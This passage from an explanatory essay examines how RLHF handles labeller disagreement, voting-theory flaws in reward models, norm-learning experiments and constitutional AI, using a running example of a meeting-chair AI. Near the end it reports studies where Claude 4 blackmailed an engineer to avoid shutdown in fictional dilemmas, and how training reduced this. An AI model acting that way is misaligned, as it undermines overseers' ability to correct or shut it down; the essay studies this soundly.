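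Clearer instructions would correct a misunderstanding of the task, and a full transcript would correct a false assumption about Omar. Labellers with different standards may move closer to agreement if they discuss examples. Labellers with opposed moral views can still disagree after all of this, and then somebody has to decide which view the chair should follow. The labels don't distinguish these cases. They can also make the conflict look greater than it is, because people who favour different answers often accept both, as Chua and colleagues' Malaysian participants did.

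### What labellers disagree about

Developers usually publish one label per pair of chatbot replies, which hides how divided the labellers were. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labellers each, including pairs that its usual release omits because labellers disagreed too much. Labellers preferred opposite replies in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where everybody saw a tie or only a slight difference.

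Zhang and colleagues then sorted samples of these divided pairs by cause:

| What labellers differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| What an unclear request meant | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
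| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the replies | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes. Most of the disputes concern length, layout and taste, which a developer could settle by letting users choose. Disputes over refusals come closest to a moral question, for example when one reply explains how to physically discipline a pet and the other says nobody should. The study is good evidence that labellers who disagree aren't simply careless, but it provides little evidence of how often they disagree about right and wrong.

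Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, looked directly for disagreement about values. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. They asked participants to hold some conversations about their own values and others about a subject that divides their community. Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether a model should share their values, rating the importance of this at 54 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides.

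People's backgrounds partly predicted what they wanted to discuss. Older participants asked more about elections, and Americans asked more about abortion than people outside the United States. But people with opposed views also raised the same questions. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Even when people discussed the same subject, their preferences differed.

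Model preferences also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, and most regions contained only a few countries.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if one group chose a model for everybody. People outside that group tended to be less satisfied. In the American sample, letting 100 white participants choose gave the population a better average result than letting a representative sample of 100 choose, but it left non-white participants worse off, which the average alone would not show.

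No model satisfied a majority of participants. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of winning when participants chose among four replies. Missing a majority is less striking with four choices, since a model no better than the others would win 25% of the time. The models also differed in the length of their replies and in how often they refused, so participants may have voted against a model for reasons other than its values.

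### Experts with different standards

Experts can also disagree about how good a reply is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness. Only about 27% of the variation in the scores reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters and from error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies concerning suicide, where mistakes are more dangerous, than about replies concerning ADHD.

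Interviews with the three psychiatrists suggested why they disagreed. The first asked mainly whether a reply could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. The second cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. The third wanted replies to allow for the user's culture and to state plainly that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Hardly any replies did so, and the third psychiatrist gave 92% of them a 2 for respecting the limits of an AI's role. The first gave a 4 on that quality in 170 cases, and the third gave a 2 in 163 of those.

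The average of 4 and 2 is 3, a score that neither psychiatrist would defend. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging erases coherent professional views. With only three raters, though, their study can't show how common each view is among psychiatrists. It also used scores, and a rater who is stricter about everything could give lower scores than the others but still rank replies the same way. Only some of the disagreement was of this kind. One psychiatrist nearly always scored replies with more empathy higher for respecting the limits too, while another's scores for the two qualities were almost unrelated, so these two would often rank replies differently.

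The chair could face the same problem with experienced mediators. One might approve any correction that doesn't humiliate Omar, while another might approve only corrections that encourage him to keep contributing.

### A confident answer to a divided question

In principle, a reward model could reflect disagreement between people by giving two replies similar scores. To test whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and measured how strongly the models favoured one reply in new pairs. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority votes gave the higher-scoring reply an average 79% chance of being preferred when labellers agreed and 80% when they were divided. The average was 82% when labellers on both sides had strong preferences.

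Majority voting explains part of this, because it gives a three-to-one vote the same label as a unanimous one. But training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. It lowered the model's confidence to 67% for pairs the labellers agreed on and 66% for pairs they disagreed on, so the model became less confident on both without learning to tell them apart.

With a weak drift penalty, a chair trained on these scores would make the favoured remark almost every time, even if half the labellers strongly objected to it.

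Using an AI judge in place of people doesn't help either. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model acting as a judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where labellers disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. In a separate set of divisive prompts where some replies complied and others refused, the judge always picked replies that complied.

### How the majority's choice can lose

A reward model that takes sides doesn't always take the majority's. Suppose the chair has three ways of dealing with the expenses:

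A: Jonas does them again, because he is quickest.

B: All four colleagues split them.

C: The colleagues draw lots, and the loser does them all.

Sixty per cent of labellers care most about speed and rank A over B over C. The other 40% think Jonas has done enough and rank B over C over A. A therefore wins a majority vote against either B or C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0.

If the developer collects equally many labels for each pair and fits the Bradley-Terry formula, B comes first:

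| Option | Average share of votes won | Fitted score, with C set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| B: split the work | 70% | 1.55 |
| A: Jonas | 60% | 1.24 |
| C: draw lots | 20% | 0 |

The fitted model predicts that 58% of labellers prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A to B. With β at 0.1 and all three options equally likely at the start, the best policy splits the work about 95% of the time.

If the developer never asks anyone to compare A with C, the labels for A and B put A ahead of B by log(60/40), or 0.41 points, and the labels for B and C put C below B. A then comes first, although no labeller has changed their mind. A and B would tie if the developer collected a third as many labels for A and C as for each of the other two pairs.

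B's victory can be defended. Nobody ranks splitting the work last, while 40% rank a third year for Jonas last. Someone could reasonably prefer B because they want a compromise, or because they think three people shouldn't be able to impose a day's work on a fourth by majority vote, the danger that Koster and colleagues' voting experiment raised.

But B wins because every labeller prefers it to drawing lots, not because the fit takes Jonas's claim into account. If we replace drawing lots with "nobody does the expenses", which everyone ranks last, A's average rises to 80% while B's stays at 70%, so Jonas gets the work. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, make the same point with five people choosing a colour. Three put blue first, and blue wins if the only alternative is red. Adding green, which nobody puts first, makes red the winner.

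Every voter in an election can rank the full, fixed list of candidates. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that RLHF labellers see only a sample of endless possible outputs. The developer's choice of which remarks labellers compare can therefore decide a moral dispute without anyone noticing.

Labellers could also influence the result by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer drawing lots to splitting the work, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to lie, such as following one labeller chosen at random. Dai and Fleisig consider lying a less pressing problem in RLHF because there are so many possible outputs. They cite work on a similar task in which about 10% of labellers had to coordinate to change the result much.

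### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the expenses example follows a general rule. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects labels but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the labeller is or which instructions the labeller followed. Their theorem assumes unlimited labels, the same number for every pair of options, and a model free to give each option any score. Under these conditions, the fitted scores rank the options by the average share of votes each wins across its pairings, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count.

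When the formula fits the data best, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A higher-scoring option has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it must also have more actual wins. In the example, the formula gives A a 42% chance against B and a 78% chance against C. Both predictions are wrong, but they average 60%, which is A's actual average.

The Borda count ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never find out about a grant that would let them afford to study.

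Suppose someone in a meeting jokes about a person's accent. 80% of people find the joke mildly funny and gain 1 point each, while 20% have been mocked for their own accents and lose 10 points each. On average, people lose 1.2 points. If the 20% lost only 1 point each, people would gain 0.6 points on average. Labellers would prefer the joke by 80 to 20 in both cases, so no method could tell from these labels whether the joke does more harm than good. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average value.

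Comparisons do give the right order when people's differences are random and follow the same pattern for every option, as with the private bonuses for dinner recipes. Judgments of respect are unlikely to meet that condition, because the same people tend to bear the harm each time. Asking people to rate each remark would show how much they care, but only if they all used the scale the same way, which the psychiatrists didn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against giving extreme preferences full weight, since a few fanatics could outweigh everyone else.

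### Which fairness conditions does the fit violate?

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It tests voting rules against conditions that seem hard to reject. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applied two of these conditions to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everybody prefers one output to another, the preferred output gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form one ranking, and the reward model can express that ranking, the scores follow it.

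In the expenses example, the fit violates the majority condition, because the majority's choices form the ranking A, B, C and the fit returns B, A, C. It satisfies Pareto optimality, since everyone prefers B to C and B scores higher. The Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality. But a real reward model can't score each output independently, because it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues proved that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the usual fit can violate both conditions.

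A reward model can score remarks in a way that contradicts a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains this with a small example, which could apply to a chair's remarks. Suppose a labeller cares a lot about tact and a little about speed, and the reward model has a limited amount of weight to divide between them. Most of the remarks it learns from differ greatly in speed and hardly at all in tact, so the model reduces its loss most by putting almost all the weight on speed. It then gives a lower score to a remark that is slightly slower and slightly more tactful, although the labeller prefers it. Disagreement among labellers can limit the weights in a similar way, because large scores increase the loss when some labels contradict them.

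A more flexible model may not prevent the unanimity violation. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of any fixed width whose weights are bounded. Better data can help a weighted-sum model, which respects unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions if the compared pairs differ equally often in every direction and by equal amounts. Even then, it can still violate the majority condition.

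These proofs show that violations can happen but not how often they do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the original counterexample relies on two nearly identical options, so choosing the wrong one might do little harm. Unanimity is also rare when there are many labellers. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a model could then prefer a reply that every principle ranks lower.

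*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the more favourable result that RLHF satisfies the majority condition if only one person labels each pair. An option that wins all its pairs then has the most wins, so it ranks first. But the majority on each pair is then just one person, and a single labeller comparing A with B would choose B 40% of the time.

Other rules satisfy both conditions. Ge and colleagues designed one based on how many rivals each option beats by majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the maximal lottery, which picks the option that beats every other by majority if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random among the contenders. They showed that some existing training methods approximate it, and in their experiments it followed majorities more reliably than standard RLHF. In the expenses example, both rules give Jonas the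 work every year. They correct how labellers' preferences are counted, but whether the majority should get its way is a separate question.

Some matters arguably shouldn't be decided by counting preferences. Mei should decide whether the chair tells the others why she leaves at three, whatever they would prefer. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. If a rule accepts every possible set of preferences and always respects unanimous ones, it can guarantee such a right to at most one individual. A developer who wants to protect both Mei's privacy and Omar's may therefore have to ignore some preferences.

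### Modelling the spread of opinion

One reply is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each output. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each output has a mean μ and a spread σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the means are 1 point apart and both spreads are 0.5, about 92% of people prefer A. If both spreads are 2, only 64% do. Means a quarter of a point apart with spreads of 0.5 would also give 64%, so the model needs other pairs to tell a divisive remark from one that is only slightly better.

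Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the bottom 1% of that range, preferred the harmful one 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

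This is a gain in safety, but the labellers were following different instructions, which is easier to detect than a moral dispute. On the datasets with individual labels, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen pair that labellers disagreed on as more divided than one they agreed on. Ordinary reward models scored 44% to 49%, slightly worse than guessing. The earlier range model scored 55% and 57%, and Zhang and colleagues' own versions, which also learned from ties and from the strength of preferences, scored 58% to 65%. These versions are better than guessing, but would still miss many disputes.

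Even with perfect detection, the developer would still have to decide what to do. Judging by the bottom 1% makes sense for dangerous instructions, but in a meeting it would give a near-veto to whoever objects most. If a few labellers were outraged whenever a junior colleague spoke before Ruth, the chair would learn never to call on Mei first.

### Stating the context

Another way to handle disagreement is to tell the reward model what the labeller had in mind. For *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer depends entirely on the context. For instance, the better essay on pineapple as a pizza topping gives facts about nutrition in one context and discusses the effect on the food industry in another. Without the context, a reward model was right 51% of the time,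 about the same as guessing. With the context, the same model was right 87% of the time, and a version trained to use context reached 98.5%.

The gains were smaller on data that Pitis and colleagues hadn't built for the purpose. Adding context raised accuracy on preferences from Chatbot Arena from 78% to 86%, and to 91% with the special training. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose only from 89% to 92%. They also found that 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful profile of the person who made them.

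GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, which Pitis and colleagues designed so that the right answer would be easy to see once the context was known. Stating the context should therefore help most when labellers misunderstood the task or assumed different facts. The context can also state a standard, such as "this team shares work by seniority" or "this team shares work equally", and the reward model can then apply whichever one it is given. Somebody still has to choose the standard, and if Ruth chooses it, the chair will follow her view.

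### Separate models and the worst-off group

Developers could also train a separate reward model for each group of labellers, or for each person. This works for goldfish poems, because every reader can have a different one, but less well for the chair, because only one person can have the floor and the four colleagues need one answer about the expenses. Separate models also need more data. If 10,000 comparisons are divided equally among five groups, each model learns from 2,000, and by the square-root bound its error more than doubles.

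If the groups have to share one policy, a method called MaxMin-RLHF trains it to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Suppose the labellers who care about speed score A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, while those who want to spare Jonas score them at 0, 2 and 1. The lowest score is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the method favours B, which splits the work. This result is attractive and doesn't depend on which group is larger.

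But comparisons don't determine the level of each group's scores. If we added 2 points to every score from the group that wants to spare Jonas, the lowest scores would become 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and Jonas would get the work. To say who is worst off, a developer needs a common zero for the groups' scores, perhaps from acceptability labels, and a common idea of how much one point matters.

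The developer also has to decide how to group labellers. Sorting them by age or nationality would not identify the people who always get the tedious work. A group that thinks women should take the minutes would get the same protection as one that objects to being humiliated. The experimental evidence is also limited. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on both personalised models and MaxMin-RLHF simulated the disagreements, using differences and group sizes that the researchers chose. Such experiments can show that a method serves a minority the researchers already know about, but not that it would find one among real labellers.

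### Does a majority have any authority?

Anyone using these methods must decide whose view should count. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish democratic answers, which leave the rules for an AI system to the people it affects, from epistocratic ones, which defer to moral experts or theories. They stress that RLHF is a technique for putting norms into a system and is itself neither democratic nor epistocratic. The labels can come from a public vote or a committee of philosophers.

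One democratic argument is that people know their own interests best. Mei knows better than an ethicist how it harms her when Jonas talks over her. This gives her testimony special weight, but it doesn't show that a majority of other people should decide her case. People also sometimes vote against their own interests, as Steingrüber and Baum point out.

Another argument treats a vote as evidence of the right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. Labellers who share a culture or a prejudice aren't independent, and on some questions most of them may be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could also vote and claim the same benefit. The theorem also assumes that the moral question has a correct answer, but many people favour democratic methods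 because they doubt that one exists or don't know how to find it.

Steingrüber and Baum find an argument about coercion more promising. Reasonable people disagree about morality, and nobody can prove their own view to everyone else's satisfaction. If a company builds its moral view into a system that others have to use, it restricts their freedom without a justification they can accept. Giving them a say might provide that justification. The argument is weaker when people can easily switch to another system, as they often can with chatbots. The four colleagues can't switch if their employer makes them use the chair.

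This gives a say to Ruth, Omar, Jonas and Mei, but not to a thousand paid labellers. The labellers have no stake in the meeting, and nobody elected them to represent the people who do. Their majority view may be useful evidence of what many people find respectful, but it has no more authority over the team than any other opinion survey.

Even a vote among the four has limits. Steingrüber and Baum note that any democratic procedure assumes some norms, such as that votes should be free and equal, and that some of the people affected may reject them. If these norms rest on the idea that all four colleagues count equally, that same idea makes it hard to defend a vote that gives Jonas the worst job every year. Requiring everyone to agree would protect him, but they might agree on too little to guide the chair.

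Defenders of expertise can also answer the charge of coercion without claiming certainty, by weighing each moral view by how plausible it is and how much is at stake if it is right. Suppose a developer gives 60% credence to the view that speed should decide, which makes giving Jonas the work 1 point better than splitting it, and 40% to the view that burdens should be shared, which makes it 3 points worse. The expected value of giving Jonas the work is 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6, so the chair should split it even though the developer thinks the opposing view is more likely. Unlike a majority vote, this method accounts for the minority view's stakes. But it requires comparing points between moral views, and the people subject to the decision may ask who gave the developer the right to set the weights. Three psychiatrists can't agree on what a chatbot should say about itself, so it wouldn't be easy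 to agree on the experts either.

Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither approach is enough alone. They favour combining expert judgment with the views of those affected, along with safeguards against any one system becoming unavoidable, but leave open which questions should go to which group. For the chair, people who know about bullying at work could write the rules against humiliation, and no vote could suspend those rules. The four colleagues could choose between seniority, equal shares and other reasonable ways of dividing work, preferably before anyone knows who will get the expenses. Jonas would also need a way to contest the result with a person, because a reward model trained on last year's votes can't take his objection into account.

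## Do learned norms carry over to new situations and communities?

A chair that works well for Ruth, Omar, Jonas and Mei may later have to run meetings for another team. People there might expect the newest member to speak first and see a private correction as going behind someone's back. The first team's labels don't cover these expectations. The labels may also become outdated for the first team, since its customs could change when Ruth retires.

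### Why a fixed reward may fall short

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell turn this problem into a general objection in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mainly discuss how AI agents will affect democracies, but their argument applies to any group with norms. They argue that a norm depends on what the group's members punish, for example with mockery or exclusion, so it changes when the members' reactions change.

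More detailed instructions don't solve the problem. Employment contracts leave gaps because an employer can't foresee every situation an employee will meet. People fill those gaps by asking what law and custom require, but law and custom have gaps too, and people can't always know in advance how a community will classify a new case. Hadfield and colleagues conclude that an AI agent has to work out the classification when it acts.

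They call the ability to do this normative competence and define it as detecting sanctions, attributing them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjusting future behaviour. Suppose the room goes quiet after the chair corrects Omar. A competent chair would notice the silence, work out whether the wording or the timing had caused it, and change that next time.

General moral principles are of limited help because many norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, are arbitrary. Researchers in this field call them "silly rules". Groups enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm. Someone chairing a meeting could not infer from a theory of fairness that the team never discusses money before lunch.

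This is a good argument against a reward model that has absorbed one team's customs, but a weaker one against a model that scores remarks by the customs visible in the transcript. If the transcript shows people frowning whenever somebody speaks before Ruth, the model could score "Mei, go ahead" lower than it would in a team without that custom. The function r(x, y) would stay fixed while x changed. But training such a model would require comparisons from many teams, labelled by people who know each team's customs. The policy would also have to infer customs from what people do. Hadfield co-wrote two experiments on how well current language models can do this.

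### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put language models into simulated places, such as a café or a clothing shop, where everybody else knew an unstated rule. The model controlled a newcomer with an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It could see where the others went, and a red X appeared on anybody who had just broken the rule. The newcomer was physically able to break the rule.

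The newcomer had 200 steps to learn. At each step it wrote down what it thought the rule was. Li and colleagues then tested it in new episodes in which it had to rely on its last statement of the rule, and in which the shortest route always broke the rule. It succeeded if it finished the errand without a single violation. The 50 rules came in four families, two of which resemble the chair's problems of turn-taking and fair division:

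| Family | What the rules control | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the rule | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Which areas and doors people may use | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | The direction or rhythm of movement | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination | How people queue at a counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Allocation | Who may take which seat, and in what order | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
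| All rules | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

Claude Opus 5 did best but still failed almost half the time. It completed 95.7% of its errands, so when it failed, it had usually broken the rule. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, more than four fifths of its failures disappeared, so it had mainly had difficulty finding out the rule rather than obeying it.

The human figures show only that the task is possible. Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, which gave about four attempts per rule, and Li and colleagues reported the best result for each rule. A typical person probably did worse.

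Once a model had learned a rule, it could usually apply it elsewhere. In places with a different layout, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell only from 55.3% to 51.3%. Conventional reinforcement learning did much worse. Li and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch on each rule for a million steps, with a penalty for every violation. The better version succeeded 12.7% of the time in the place where it had trained and 2.0% in new ones. These networks started with no knowledge of language or people, so the results provide little evidence about a reward model that starts from a language model. They do show that penalizing violations does not necessarily teach a rule in a way that carries over.

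### Learning only from one's own mistakes

The models improved their statements of the rule mainly after breaking it themselves. They learned less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. Human participants more often said they had relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that nobody could come within six squares of a person from another group. It then watched others make 173 such moves without punishment and kept its theory, until a penalty for one of its own moves made it reconsider. Those 173 moves should have been decisive. Even if the group punished only one violation in ten, the chance of seeing 173 violations in a row go unpunished would be

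0.9¹⁷³ ≈ 0.00000001

or about one in 80 million.

The set-up may have contributed to this failure. The model kept a permanent record of violations but otherwise had access to only the last ten steps, so it could no longer use most of the acceptable moves as examples. But at about three acceptable moves a step, it would still have had access to around 30 of them.

A chair that learns this way would have to humiliate Omar before it learned not to. It would also get much less evidence than the newcomer did, because people in meetings often don't object to violations, whereas in NormGym the rules never change and every violation brings an immediate, visible sanction. Suppose this team has a norm against interrupting but objects to only one interruption in ten. If Jonas cuts Mei off twice, the chance that nobody objects either time is 0.9², or 81%, so the chair would learn very little from two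 interruptions about whether the team minds them.

Li and colleagues also tried to train normative competence directly. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. Training it to pick the rule from a list raised its success rate from 0% to 3.9%, and training it to choose acceptable actions raised the rate to 2.0%. Training it to judge other people's actions did not raise the rate by itself, but training it both to judge and to choose actions raised the rate to 13.7%.

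The improvement is small in absolute terms. With three test episodes for each of 17 rules, 13.7% would be seven successes out of 51. Some of the gain came from the trained model finishing more of its errands, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might benefit more, but Li and colleagues did not train one.

### Copying habits along with norms

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used silence as a less informative sanction. Three language models discussed difficult exam questions. Two of them followed a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the third, the newcomer, also followed the norm, the other two shared their reasoning, which helped it answer; otherwise they replied "No response."

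A newcomer model with access only to its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when Claude Sonnet, a leading model, wrote its messages. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that analyzed the other models' messages and edited the newcomer's drafts to match them. This helped a lot, though the results varied widely with the type of norm and the model doing the editing.

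Next, they gave the two established models personal habits unrelated to the norm, and the newcomer copied these too. In one group, where the norm was to include a certain symbol, the component concluded that every message also needed a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". It also invented purposes for them, such as using triangles to mark secondary points in a list. The better a model followed the true norm, the more habits it copied. Versions that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied somewhat fewer habits, but still copied some.

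Copying everything is a reasonable precaution when it has no drawback, since a message with all four features will get an answer. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a drawback by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the other models long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. The language models mostly kept copying, and couldn't fit both the norm and the answer within the limit. With the strongest editing model, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. The drop was especially steep for models that had copied most before, which suggests that copying, and not just the word limit, caused it.

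NormGym gave a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and had everybody else perform an irrelevant action as well. The model never mistook this action for the rule, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. The two findings are compatible because GPT-5.6 Sol was a stronger model than the small newcomer in the discussions, and Li and colleagues tested it only on rules it had already learned. The red X also showed which move had caused offence, whereas silence could have been a response to anything in the message.

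Meetings are closer to the discussions in this respect, because people rarely explain why they have gone quiet. If Ruth opens every meeting with a joke about the coffee, a chair that copies indiscriminately might start doing the same. It might also learn to cut Mei off, since Jonas does so regularly.

### Following a group that is wrong

Even with perfect normative competence, the chair might treat Mei badly. If nobody ever objects when Jonas interrupts her, the chair could correctly conclude that this team permits the interruptions.

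Hadfield and colleagues partly anticipate this. They distinguish competence from compliance, which means keeping to the group's standards even when nobody would punish a violation. They also draw on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who helps people avoid what deserves blame, whether or not anybody would blame them. That observer might well take Mei's side. But their formula for compliance counts how many more punishable actions an agent takes than the group's established pattern would involve. If the group has classified interrupting Mei as acceptable, a chair that interrupts her gets a perfect score.

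What a group upholds may not be right, so a developer who wants the chair to follow harmless customs and resist harmful ones needs a standard from outside the team.

Neither experiment tested RLHF on human comparisons. Li and colleagues evaluated commercial models without separating the effects of their different kinds of training, and their own fine-tuning rewarded answers that a program could check against the hidden rule. Wynn and colleagues gave the newcomer extra components without retraining it. They argue that RLHF aims at a target chosen in advance, which could plausibly explain the failures, but their experiments don't isolate that cause. A direct test would collect comparisons in, say, 30 teams with different customs, train a chair on the comparisons from 20 teams, and check whether it picked up the customs of the other ten.

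### Letting an AI judge apply written principles

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it was told the rule than when it had to work it out, so an obvious response to these difficulties is to write the norms down. DeepMind wrote rules for Sparrow, but people still labelled the violations. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, also uses written norms, but a language model does much of the labelling.

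The developer gives this AI judge the transcript, one or more candidate remarks and a written principle, such as "Correct mistakes without embarrassing the person who made them." The judge can choose the better of two remarks, and the developer can train a reward model on these choices just as on a person's. The judge can also label a single remark as acceptable or unacceptable under the principle, or rewrite it. For example, it might change "Omar, that's wrong. Please check before you speak" to "That was last year's figure; this year we have 12,000," and the chair can then learn to imitate the new version.

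The principles can run to many pages. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* publicly describes how the company wants its general-purpose models to think and behave, and OpenAI's Model Spec is comparable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) explains that a principle can guide a model only if the model has already learned what words such as "helpful" and "harmless" mean, which it does from the vast amount of human writing it is first trained on.

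Training still uses human comparisons alongside these documents. In the original version of constitutional AI, people compared answers for helpfulness while the AI judge compared them for harmlessness. Anthropic's 2026 system card indicates that the company still collects human comparisons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that when Anthropic trained Claude 4 in 2025, ordinary RLHF data from chats made up the vast majority of the material meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. They credit much of the later improvement to other material, most of it written or selected by AI. Neither the system card nor *Teaching Claude Why* establishes how much the comparisons contribute to the models' judgments of fairness or respect.

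### Teaching reasons along with behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that this was largely because the RLHF data consisted of conversations and left out situations like those in the dilemmas, where the model acted on its own with tools such as email. Training on conversations had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. They think that in the unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

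Kutasov and colleagues first collected about 10,000 examples of the model refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas, used an AI judge to filter out the bad ones, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate the rest. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering the examples with the reward model from RLHF worked even worse. They believe that this reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such settings. If they are right, this is a clear case of a learned reward failing to carry over, though it concerns only one reward model from 2025.

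Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning worked much better, reducing the rate of misbehaviour to about 3%. The most efficient training material was quite different from the test and consisted of conversations in which the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Claude wrote the answers and then rewrote each one to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Training on these conversations achieved a similar improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Without the rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time, compared with about 1% with it.

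A second approach trained the model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The chair's developer could apply these results by training it to advise a manager on how to correct a nervous new colleague, and to explain its advice. This might also improve the way the chair corrects Omar. But the experiments dealt with blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, which almost everybody condemns. A model can apply a rule against blackmail in any setting because the rule doesn't change. Teams differ on whether the newest member speaks first, and the chair can't work out a team's custom by reasoning about ethics.

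Reading about principles can also change what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a set of principles before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if they had read about different principles. Suppose two models that chair meetings learn from the same transcripts, in which the floor passes regularly between speakers. One has read that this shows equal respect, and the other that it keeps meetings lively. If a speaker needs a long time to find her words, the first model might wait for her, while the second might move on.

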